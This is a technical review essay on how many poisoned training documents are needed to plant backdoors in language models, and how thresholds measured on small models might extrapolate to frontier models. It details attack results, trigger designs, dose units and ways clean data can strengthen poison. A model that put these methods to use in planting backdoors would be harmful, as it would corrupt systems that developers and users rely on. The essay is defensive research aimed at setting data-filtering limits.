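# Extrapolating data-poisoning thresholds from small models to frontier models

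## Why poisoning thresholds have to be extrapolated

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. For large language models, the concern is mainly the public web, because developers collect much of their training text there and anyone can add to it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt models of every size they trained, up to about 13 billion parameters. The models that companies sell today are much bigger. Developers deciding how strictly to filter their data, and officials judging whether the filtering is good enough, need a figure for those bigger models. No published experiment provides one, so they have to extrapolate from the smaller models.

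### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to better predict each next token. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The training recipe is the full set of these choices, including the data mix and the order of the stages.

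Poisoned data can enter at any stage of training, but pretraining is the most exposed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) points out that developers usually curate their post-training data privately. However, outside contractors often supply some of that data.

Much of the research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests of the model's abilities show little sign of it. Researchers instead give the model inputs that contain the trigger and measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those inputs that produce the planted behaviour.

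Larger models usually get more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained at that ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model they trained this way. At that ratio, a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion.

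This growth in data is why model size matters for poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used. If attackers need a fixed percentage, poisoning gets harder as models grow. If they instead need a fixed number of documents, larger models are no harder to poison, and probably easier, because a larger dataset gives attackers more places to insert the documents.

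### The dose-response curve

The dose is the amount of poisoned data a model is trained on, in a stated unit such as documents, tokens or share of the data. The effect is the outcome that counts as harm, measured at a stated stage of training. A dose-response curve plots the effect against the dose.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one of two named entities. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the favoured entity 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data. This rose to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of tokens, 64.8% at 0.01%, and 73.9% at 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in dose therefore made the shift about six times as large, and the poison did not suddenly start to work at any point in that range.

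A curve can also be smooth all the way to zero. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general damage instead of a planted behaviour. They measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than a matched clean model does, using perplexity, a standard score on which higher means worse. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

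Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the data. On a curve like this every dose does some harm. Both constants also drifted with model size and with how long training had run, so a curve measured on one model does not simply carry over to the next.

A threshold is a point someone chooses on a dose-response curve, the smallest dose that produces a stated effect with a stated probability. Toxicologists use a version of this called the benchmark dose, which they read off a fitted curve. For backdoors, it is often convenient to give each training run a yes-or-no result by counting the backdoor as installed if the run's attack success rate (ASR) passes a stated cutoff. The curve then shows the fraction of runs that install the backdoor at each dose.

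A poisoning threshold depends on the attack, the training recipe and the effect being measured, as well as on the model, as experiments by Hu and colleagues show. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then post-trained them on clean data to act as computer-operating agents. The planted behaviour was running an attacker's command. The researchers counted a test prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

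| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

If harm is defined as an ASR of 50%, a dose of 0.1% with the ordinary-text trigger is above the threshold for the two larger models and below it for the smallest. With the rare string, the same dose is below the threshold for all three. If any success counts as harm, even a dose of 0.0005% is above the threshold for the largest model, whose ASR was still above zero at that dose.

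The stage at which the attack is measured matters just as much. In the same experiments, ASR was low straight after pretraining and rose sharply once SFT had taught the models the format in which agents receive their instructions. In the propaganda experiments, SFT instead weakened the planted preference, especially in bigger models. About 40% of the effect survived at 65 million parameters, but under 15% survived at 709 million and 1.3 billion. After post-training, larger models were therefore more compromised than smaller ones in the first experiments but less compromised in the propaganda experiments. This may be because the first attack planted a command tied to a trigger, while the second planted a general preference for one name. But the recipes also differed, and the published results do not show which difference was responsible.

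The same caution applies to the finding that 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly points out that this does not prove the same number could install a complicated data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

### Down the dose axis and up the scale axis

Extrapolating poisoning results can mean either of two things, which toxicology has long distinguished. A toxicologist gives a few dozen rats a large dose of a chemical because a small dose would produce too few illnesses to measure. Estimating what a small dose would have done to the rats is called low-dose extrapolation, and estimating what the chemical does to people is called animal-to-human scaling. Each needs its own evidence and assumptions.

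In data poisoning, low-dose extrapolation keeps the model fixed and estimates what happens at smaller doses, or for rarer effects, than anyone has tested. If an attack installs a backdoor in half of all training runs at 200 documents, a developer may want to know the dose at which it would do so in one run in a thousand. The answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating dose to the chance of installation. If that chance is proportional to the dose, the answer is 0.4 of a document, so even a single document is too many. If the odds rise with the eighth power of the dose, which gives a much steeper curve through the same measured point, the answer is about 84 documents.

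Extrapolating up the scale axis means estimating the threshold for the same effect in a larger model. Suppose a model's threshold is 250 documents, and its developer builds another with 100 times the parameters and training data. The new model's threshold would still be 250 if the threshold is a fixed number of documents, but 25,000 if it is a fixed share of the training data. It could also fall below 250, since larger models tend to learn more from each example.

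Reporting poison as a percentage of training data makes it easy to confuse extrapolating to larger models with extrapolating to lower doses. In the work of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The percentage fell because the larger model was trained on more clean text. The dose, measured in documents, stayed the same, so this result is evidence about scale. Their evidence about lower doses comes from a separate result, in which they saw no successful attack with 100 documents. A decision about a frontier model will often need both extrapolations, because a developer wants to keep the chance of a backdoor small in a model nobody has deliberately poisoned.

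For a defender extrapolating along either the dose or scale axis, the cautious assumption is that fewer documents suffice for an attack. Setting the threshold too high leaves the model exposed to some attacks, while setting it too low means spending more than necessary on filtering. Caution means not relying on the dose curve to drop steeply just below the tested range, or on extra clean data to dilute the poison as scale increases. But an estimate can be too cautious to be useful, like the 0.4 of a document above, which doesn't help anyone who has to train a model on web text.

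The most serious flaw in the comparison with toxicology is that an attacker can improve the poison, whereas a chemical's toxicity stays the same. A measured threshold is therefore only the lowest dose that anyone has made work so far.

### How far away the frontier is

The best-documented large model is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens for it, and 284 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any given token. Souly and colleagues trained dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

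Other developers have disclosed less. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it still trailed the most powerful closed models. About 104 billion of those parameters are active, and Moonshot did not publish the number of training tokens, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In October the French company Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

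| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest poisoned by Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100 billion |
| Largest poisoned by Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | not published |

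There are no official figures for the size or training data of the strongest closed models, only hints. One hint is an unconfirmed Free Press Journal report, *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model*, which likens the model's scale to that of Anthropic's Mythos.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 123 times the total parameters of the largest poisoned model and 127 times the training tokens, but less than four times the active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the same number of active parameters as the largest poisoned model, 13 billion, but 123 times the training data. It is unclear whether to treat it as a model of tested size with far more clean text or as a much bigger model, and the choice could change a projection considerably.

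Models can also be compared by the computing power used to train them, which a common rule of thumb puts at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. By that rule, the largest model that researchers have reported poisoning from scratch took about 2 × 10^22 operations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly 10^25, some 480 times as many. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to pass 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Each of those would have used at least about 5,000 times as much computing power as the largest poisoned model.

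The dilution is just as far outside the tested range. The 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, and would make up one in 79 million in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

Extrapolating from small models to frontier models takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to review the existing experiments and decide how to measure the dose and the effect, since a threshold in documents and a threshold in percentages lead to very different forecasts. The next is to estimate the threshold at a single model size, then extend that estimate to doses and probabilities too small to observe directly. The result can then be projected to larger models and checked against what theory predicts for them. A working limit based on that projection needs a margin for whatever nobody has measured, including better attacks. The last step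 is to predict the result for a larger model before training it, then test the prediction.

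## The experiments behind the 250-document figure

Any projection to frontier models has to rely most on the training runs that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. They tested the assumption that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data.

### The fixed-share assumption

The assumption came partly from researchers' habit of reporting the percentage of fine-tuning data they had poisoned, even when the number of examples was more striking. In 2023, for example, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat words they chose as negative.

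In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also measured poison as a percentage of the data, but in pretraining. They let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion in every trillion, and argued that this was realistic. Earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose recipe they followed. From this they calculated that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the training data.

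The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried four attacks on each. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. Two of these used a trigger, one to make the model produce gibberish and the other to make it repeat its private instructions. The third needed no trigger and biased the model towards a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth attack, a trigger intended to switch off the model's refusals of harmful requests, had no measurable effect after post-training.

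Gibberish was the most potent of the four attacks, appearing in up to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, so Zhang and colleagues used it to find the smallest share of poisoned data that would work. They reduced the share in tenfold steps from 0.1% to 0.0001% and found a clear effect down to 0.001%. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models leaked their instructions more readily, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern, and earlier studies of fine-tuning had disagreed.

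These runs could not show whether the share or the count of poisoned tokens mattered, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens. The amount of data per parameter also fell from about 166 tokens for the smallest model to 14 for the largest. If the count is what matters, the threshold for gibberish lies somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens. Souly and colleagues later found a range within that, 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, although they measured the effect before post-training and Zhang and colleagues measured it after.

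### Seventy-two pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the clean data with model size, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the documents' share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, and the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest.

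Each combination received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. This produced 24 set-ups, and the team trained each with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute took part, and its announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, calls this the largest study of data poisoning to date.

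The experiments planted the gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, a low-stakes behaviour chosen because researchers can measure it in a model fresh from pretraining. They can't do that with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. Testing such a backdoor would have meant post-training every model first.

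Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Text with a perplexity of 50 is roughly as unpredictable as an even choice among 50 tokens at every step. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the damage to the text was easy to see at that level.

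The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the average rise in perplexity at the end of training was above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens.

Anthropic, whose researchers also took part, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. These charts give more detail than the pass-or-fail result. The approximate values for 250 documents are below.

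| Model | Point in training when gibberish began | Poisoned documents seen by then | Perplexity rise late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others. If the cutoff had been 300 instead of 50, the attack on that model would have counted as a failure, and the threshold would have appeared to fall as models grew. With 500 documents the difference disappeared. All four models began producing gibberish about a quarter of the way through training and ended with rises of between 355 and 460. Three runs per set-up are too few to tell whether the smallest model's slow start was noise or a weak sign that larger models need less poison, but either way the larger models did not need more.

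The charts also suggest that 100 documents may not be a safe dose. One chart plots the runs with 250 and 500 documents by the number of poisoned documents seen so far, and it shows the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to produce gibberish after 100 to 125. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended close to the point where the backdoor usually appeared. Anthropic is a little more careful than the paper, and writes that 100 documents did not "robustly" backdoor any model. Three failures per set-up don't rule out a substantial chance of success.

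The main comparison is hard to interpret because model size and clean data grew together. A constant count of poisoned documents could hide two opposing effects, with extra clean data weakening the poison while larger models learn more from each example. Additional runs on the two smaller models help separate these effects, because they varied the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The gibberish still began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, 150 to 250 for the smaller model and 100 to 200 for the larger of the two, so dilution evidently had little effect over that range. But Souly and colleagues made no such runs at 7 or 13 billion parameters, and a factor of four is small compared with the extra data a frontier model trains on.

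"Near-constant" is also imprecise. The experiments tested only three doses, so the pass-or-fail results place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. The threshold could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without changing any result.

### Changing the behaviour and the mixing

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. This let the team resume training the 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through and add poison, instead of training from scratch. The poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a somewhat better stand-in for a harmful backdoor than producing gibberish, because a model that switches language is still writing coherently.

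Over 300 further training steps, the team varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples showed similar attack success rates, regardless of that share. In a related test, a poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks.

How the poison was spread across batches did matter. A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch, which is called a step. Souly and colleagues tested poisoned batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. The higher that share, the more poisoned examples the model needed in total. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, so putting more poisoned examples into the same step partly wastes them.

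If they are right, the quantity that stays constant is closer to the number of training steps that include a poisoned document than to the number of poisoned documents. In ordinary pretraining the two numbers are nearly the same, because a few hundred documents scattered at random through billions of tokens will mostly land in separate batches. The numbers would differ if an attacker's documents arrived in clumps.

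The team also used the Pythia checkpoints to test whether earlier clean training protects a model. They started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps of a 143,000-step run and trained each one on batches containing only poisoned examples. They kept the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, the same throughout. All three reached a high ASR after about four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. Four batches is about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. That fits the idea that each poisoned example has less effect when many share a batch, although the backdoor behaviour was also different.

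### Fine-tuning, learning rate and order

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data more widely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 to 100,000 examples to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. ASR again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The design limits what this result proves, because the team added a harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned example. The number of refusals therefore rose with the number of poisoned examples, and only the harmless data varied independently.

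The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and saw the same pattern, although that model needed more poisoned examples. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service works. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German instead, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The equations they fitted to the fine-tuning results include a very weak dependence on dataset size.

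Changing the learning rate moved the threshold much more than a hundredfold change in clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. This matters for projecting to larger models because developers usually train them at lower learning rates, which on its own would raise the threshold.

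The order of the data also affected the outcome, in ways the team could not fully explain. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered throughout the data. When they all came at the end, the attack still worked with about 100 examples and a constant learning rate, but it mostly failed when the learning rate declined over the run, because the last steps were then too small. When they all came at the start, the model could learn the backdoor from as few as 20 examples and then largely lose it during the clean fine-tuning afterward.

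Twenty poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning had no effect. The only difference was the clean fine-tuning that came first, so that must have made the backdoor harder to learn, and a shorter stretch of it protected the model less. This is hard to reconcile with the Pythia result, where earlier clean training offered no protection. Souly and colleagues call the effect path dependence and leave it for future work. Clean data mattered little when the poison was evenly spread, but it may still matter at some stages of training or when the poison is placed differently.

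### Survival through later training

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not survive until the model is released. Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and ASR slowly fell. Every model started near 100%, but the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. ASR fell faster for one mixture than for another at first, but was higher for that mixture after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, they did not draw a general rule. In the Llama experiments with the poison at the start, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced ASR almost to zero.

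The team simulated alignment training, the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful behaviour, on the models that switched to German, but did not post-train the gibberish models. A reply in German stood in for a harmful reply, and the training taught the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. For GPT-3.5-turbo models poisoned with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, about 100 of these training examples brought ASR below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero, with or without ordinary instruction training beforehand.

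This is encouraging for defenders, but the simulation made their task easier than it would be in practice. Every training example showed the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real developer does not know what behaviour an attacker has planted. When Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose post-training, an attack that made models produce gibberish survived with only 0.001% of the pretraining data poisoned. Other researchers have found that backdoors can survive safety training, more often in larger models, but they planted those backdoors during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive.

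One later study has directly tested 250 documents with a more harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2025 paper, used 250 documents to plant their command-running backdoor in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on its own Chinchilla-optimal dataset. After post-training, ASR was 0% at all three sizes, with a single run at each.

### How far the result reaches

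The runs support the claim that simple backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, before post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they ask whether more complex behaviours need more data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails than to make them produce gibberish.

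Two of the study's researchers wrote in an announcement for their Oxford research group that 250 documents can be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume", which goes beyond the range they tested. In the paper, Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. For models above 13 billion parameters, that conclusion depends on the number of poisoned documents needed staying nearly constant, which an extrapolation has to establish.

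The figure has become a working assumption. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* uses it to estimate that an attacker would have to poison between 100,000 and a million web pages for 250 documents to reach the final training data. That estimate is reasonable for a gibberish backdoor but could be far too low for anything harder to teach.

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is *SilentCall* (2026), which describes 161 fine-tuning runs that planted a hidden agent behaviour in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and the backdoor counted as installed if its attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000, and the poisoned share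 showed no steady relation to success. These results support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They do not support any particular number, since the backdoor needed roughly ten times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch language. The difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap, because the cutoffs and training recipes also differed.

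The finding also applies only to planted behaviours. To measure general damage, Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the training data than backdoor researchers do. A few hundred bad documents are unlikely to noticeably lower the overall quality of a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned fine-tuning examples could fail to teach a backdoor by itself, yet teach it reliably once they added clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation, worked out in a toy model, is that the clean examples show the model which feature the planted behaviour depends on. Clean training data can therefore strengthen the poison instead of diluting it, so a threshold measured against one body of clean text may not hold against another.

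## Deciding what to count as the dose and as the effect

Anyone projecting a poisoning threshold to a larger model must first choose a unit for the dose and an outcome to count as the effect. Either choice can change the answer by orders of magnitude. For example, when the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues is projected to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the threshold stays at 250 if it is a fixed number of documents, but if it is a fixed share of the training data, it rises to about 32,000 documents based on the 13-billion-parameter model, or about 690,000 based on the 600-million-parameter one.

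### Units of dose

The dose in data poisoning can be measured as a count of poisoned documents or as a share of the data, much as toxicologists can measure a dose in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Ten milligrams is 40 milligrams per kilogram for a 250-gram rat. The same dose for a 70-kilogram person is 10 milligrams by the first measure and 2,800 milligrams by the second. Toxicologists usually use the second, because a bigger body dilutes a chemical more. Clean data takes the place of the body in this comparison, but it does not always dilute poison and can even strengthen it, so we can't choose the unit for data poisoning by analogy with toxicology.

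The number of poisoned documents is a good measure of an attacker's effort, since the attacker has to get each one into the training data, but documents vary too much in length for it to be a good way to compare experiments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' were only about 200 tokens long, judging by the counts and percentages they give. This partly explains why 250 documents worked in Souly and colleagues' study and had no effect in Hu and colleagues'. The 250 that failed contained about an eighth as many tokens, and the behaviour they were meant to instil was more complicated and had to survive post-training.

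Another possible unit is the number of training steps that include any poison, which Souly and colleagues suspect is the dose that matters. At high doses, it can differ greatly from the number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues used batches of about 786,000 tokens, so training on a corpus of 100 billion tokens took roughly 122,000 steps. If the poisoned documents are spread at random, 50,000 of them appear in about 41,000 steps and 500,000 appear in nearly every step. Ten times as many documents therefore poison only about three times as many steps.

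| Experiment | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of tokens | Steps with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | about 250 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, low dose | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | about 2,500 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, middle dose | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | about 41,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, main dose | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | about 120,000 |

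By documents, the low dose of Hu and colleagues is ten times that of Souly and colleagues. By tokens, the two are nearly equal.

Fine-tuning further complicates measuring the dose, because developers often train on the same dataset several times. The runs in *SilentCall* used each example twice, while Clarke and colleagues used each one ten times in their main experiment. A dose of 5,000 examples can therefore mean 5,000 exposures in one pass or 50,000 in ten.

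None of these units measures the poison's potency. Hu and colleagues tested two styles of poisoned document at the same 0.1% dose in the same 4-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary-text trigger, one style produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. With a rare-string trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0%. A number of documents therefore means little without a description of the poison. Even with that description, a working limit has to allow for more potent poison than anyone has tested.

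### When the count matters and when the share does

An experiment can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data only if it varies the poisoned and clean data independently. The fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* did this, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor.

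The paper also argues that because installation did not rise steadily with the share, the share did not matter. This argument is weaker, since installation did rise overall, from none of 18 runs when poison made up less than 15% of the data to all four runs when it made up more than 65%. The one dip, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, could easily be chance. One would expect an overall rise even if only the count mattered, because runs with more poisoned examples tend to have a higher share too. The failures below 750 are better evidence for the count. But every run went through its data twice, so adding clean examples also added training steps, which might have hidden some dilution.

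The study also found no sharp line between doses that worked and doses that failed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Two passed the study's 90% cutoff for installation, and three would have passed a cutoff of 85%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss could not have told which runs had failed. Two successes in four runs are compatible with a true installation probability from about 7% to 93%.

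In the sweep, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a model learned the behaviour, but the amount of clean data helped determine whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 clean examples, the typical model that learned the behaviour showed it on 94% of prompts without the trigger, so it hardly counts as having a backdoor.

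The share of poisoned examples mattered more directly in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which planted a general liking for a person, country or religion, with no trigger. The paper measured this liking by asking a model 50 versions of a question about its favourite and counting how often it named the target. In Google's open model Gemma-3, doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, which kept the poisoned share at 40%. This is thin evidence for a general rule because it covers only one doubling, in one model and for one target, Catholicism. The kind of question in the training data also mattered a great deal. The model named the target more than half the time after training with 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time with 5,000 poisoned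 answers to moderately open-ended ones.

The trigger probably explains why the results differ. Suppose that a share s of the training examples answer a certain kind of question in a poisoned way and the rest answer it normally. A model that fits this data perfectly gives the poisoned answer with probability s, so every clean example weakens the effect. If instead every poisoned example contains a trigger and no clean example does, a model that fits the data perfectly gives the poisoned answer whenever the trigger appears, however much clean data there is. The threshold is then the number of poisoned examples the model needs to learn the association, rather than their share of the data.

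Real training does not fit the data perfectly, and Clarke and colleagues point to at least one apparent exception, a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to plant a triggered backdoor. In that study, the poison corrupted a separate model that scores answers, and those scores were then used to train the language model. This indirect route may be why clean data offered more protection.

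Studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general, also tend to give thresholds as shares of the data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) puts the threshold at 10–25% incorrect data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the effect appeared once 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject. But every dataset in the second study held 6,000 examples, so 25% always meant 1,500. For a developer with 600,000 examples, the result is consistent with a threshold of either 1,500 bad examples or 150,000.

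### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, which neither unit by itself predicts. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists, but they contained no German. Every request for a list included the trigger, the name Michael. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean number lists to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

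The extra training steps did not cause this, because training for equally long on the poisoned examples alone had no effect. Even with 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, at most 4% of responses were in German.

The researchers then fixed the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison. German responses peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. Increasing the dose from 9,000 poisoned examples to 30,000 therefore eliminated the effect, contrary to the usual assumption that a larger dose has at least as large an effect. The count still mattered, because with 100,000 clean examples the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. The kind of clean data also mattered, since the German responses disappeared when the team used general instructions instead of clean number lists.

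Clarke and colleagues describe this pattern with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the planted behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure, in numbers of examples, how hard it is for the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c, so a model that has seen only poisoned examples links the behaviour to the task of listing numbers. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link, so the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead.

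With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples added. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned examples, L is 25%. As the amount of matching clean data grows without limit, the formula approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), where the only remaining variable is n_p, the number of poisoned examples.

That limit would fit the constant count seen in pretraining, where clean text is plentiful, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They also found that clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, and pretraining poison is usually far sparser than that. It is safer to conclude that testing suspect data alone can badly underestimate its effect. A developer who fine-tuned a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would see nothing wrong, then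 get a working backdoor after adding them to a larger dataset of the same kind.

For projections to larger models, it is reasonable to measure the dose as the number of poisoned examples when studying triggered behaviours, and to test both the number and the share of training data when studying general shifts in behaviour. Where the evidence is unclear, the number is the more cautious choice.

### Model size with and without more data

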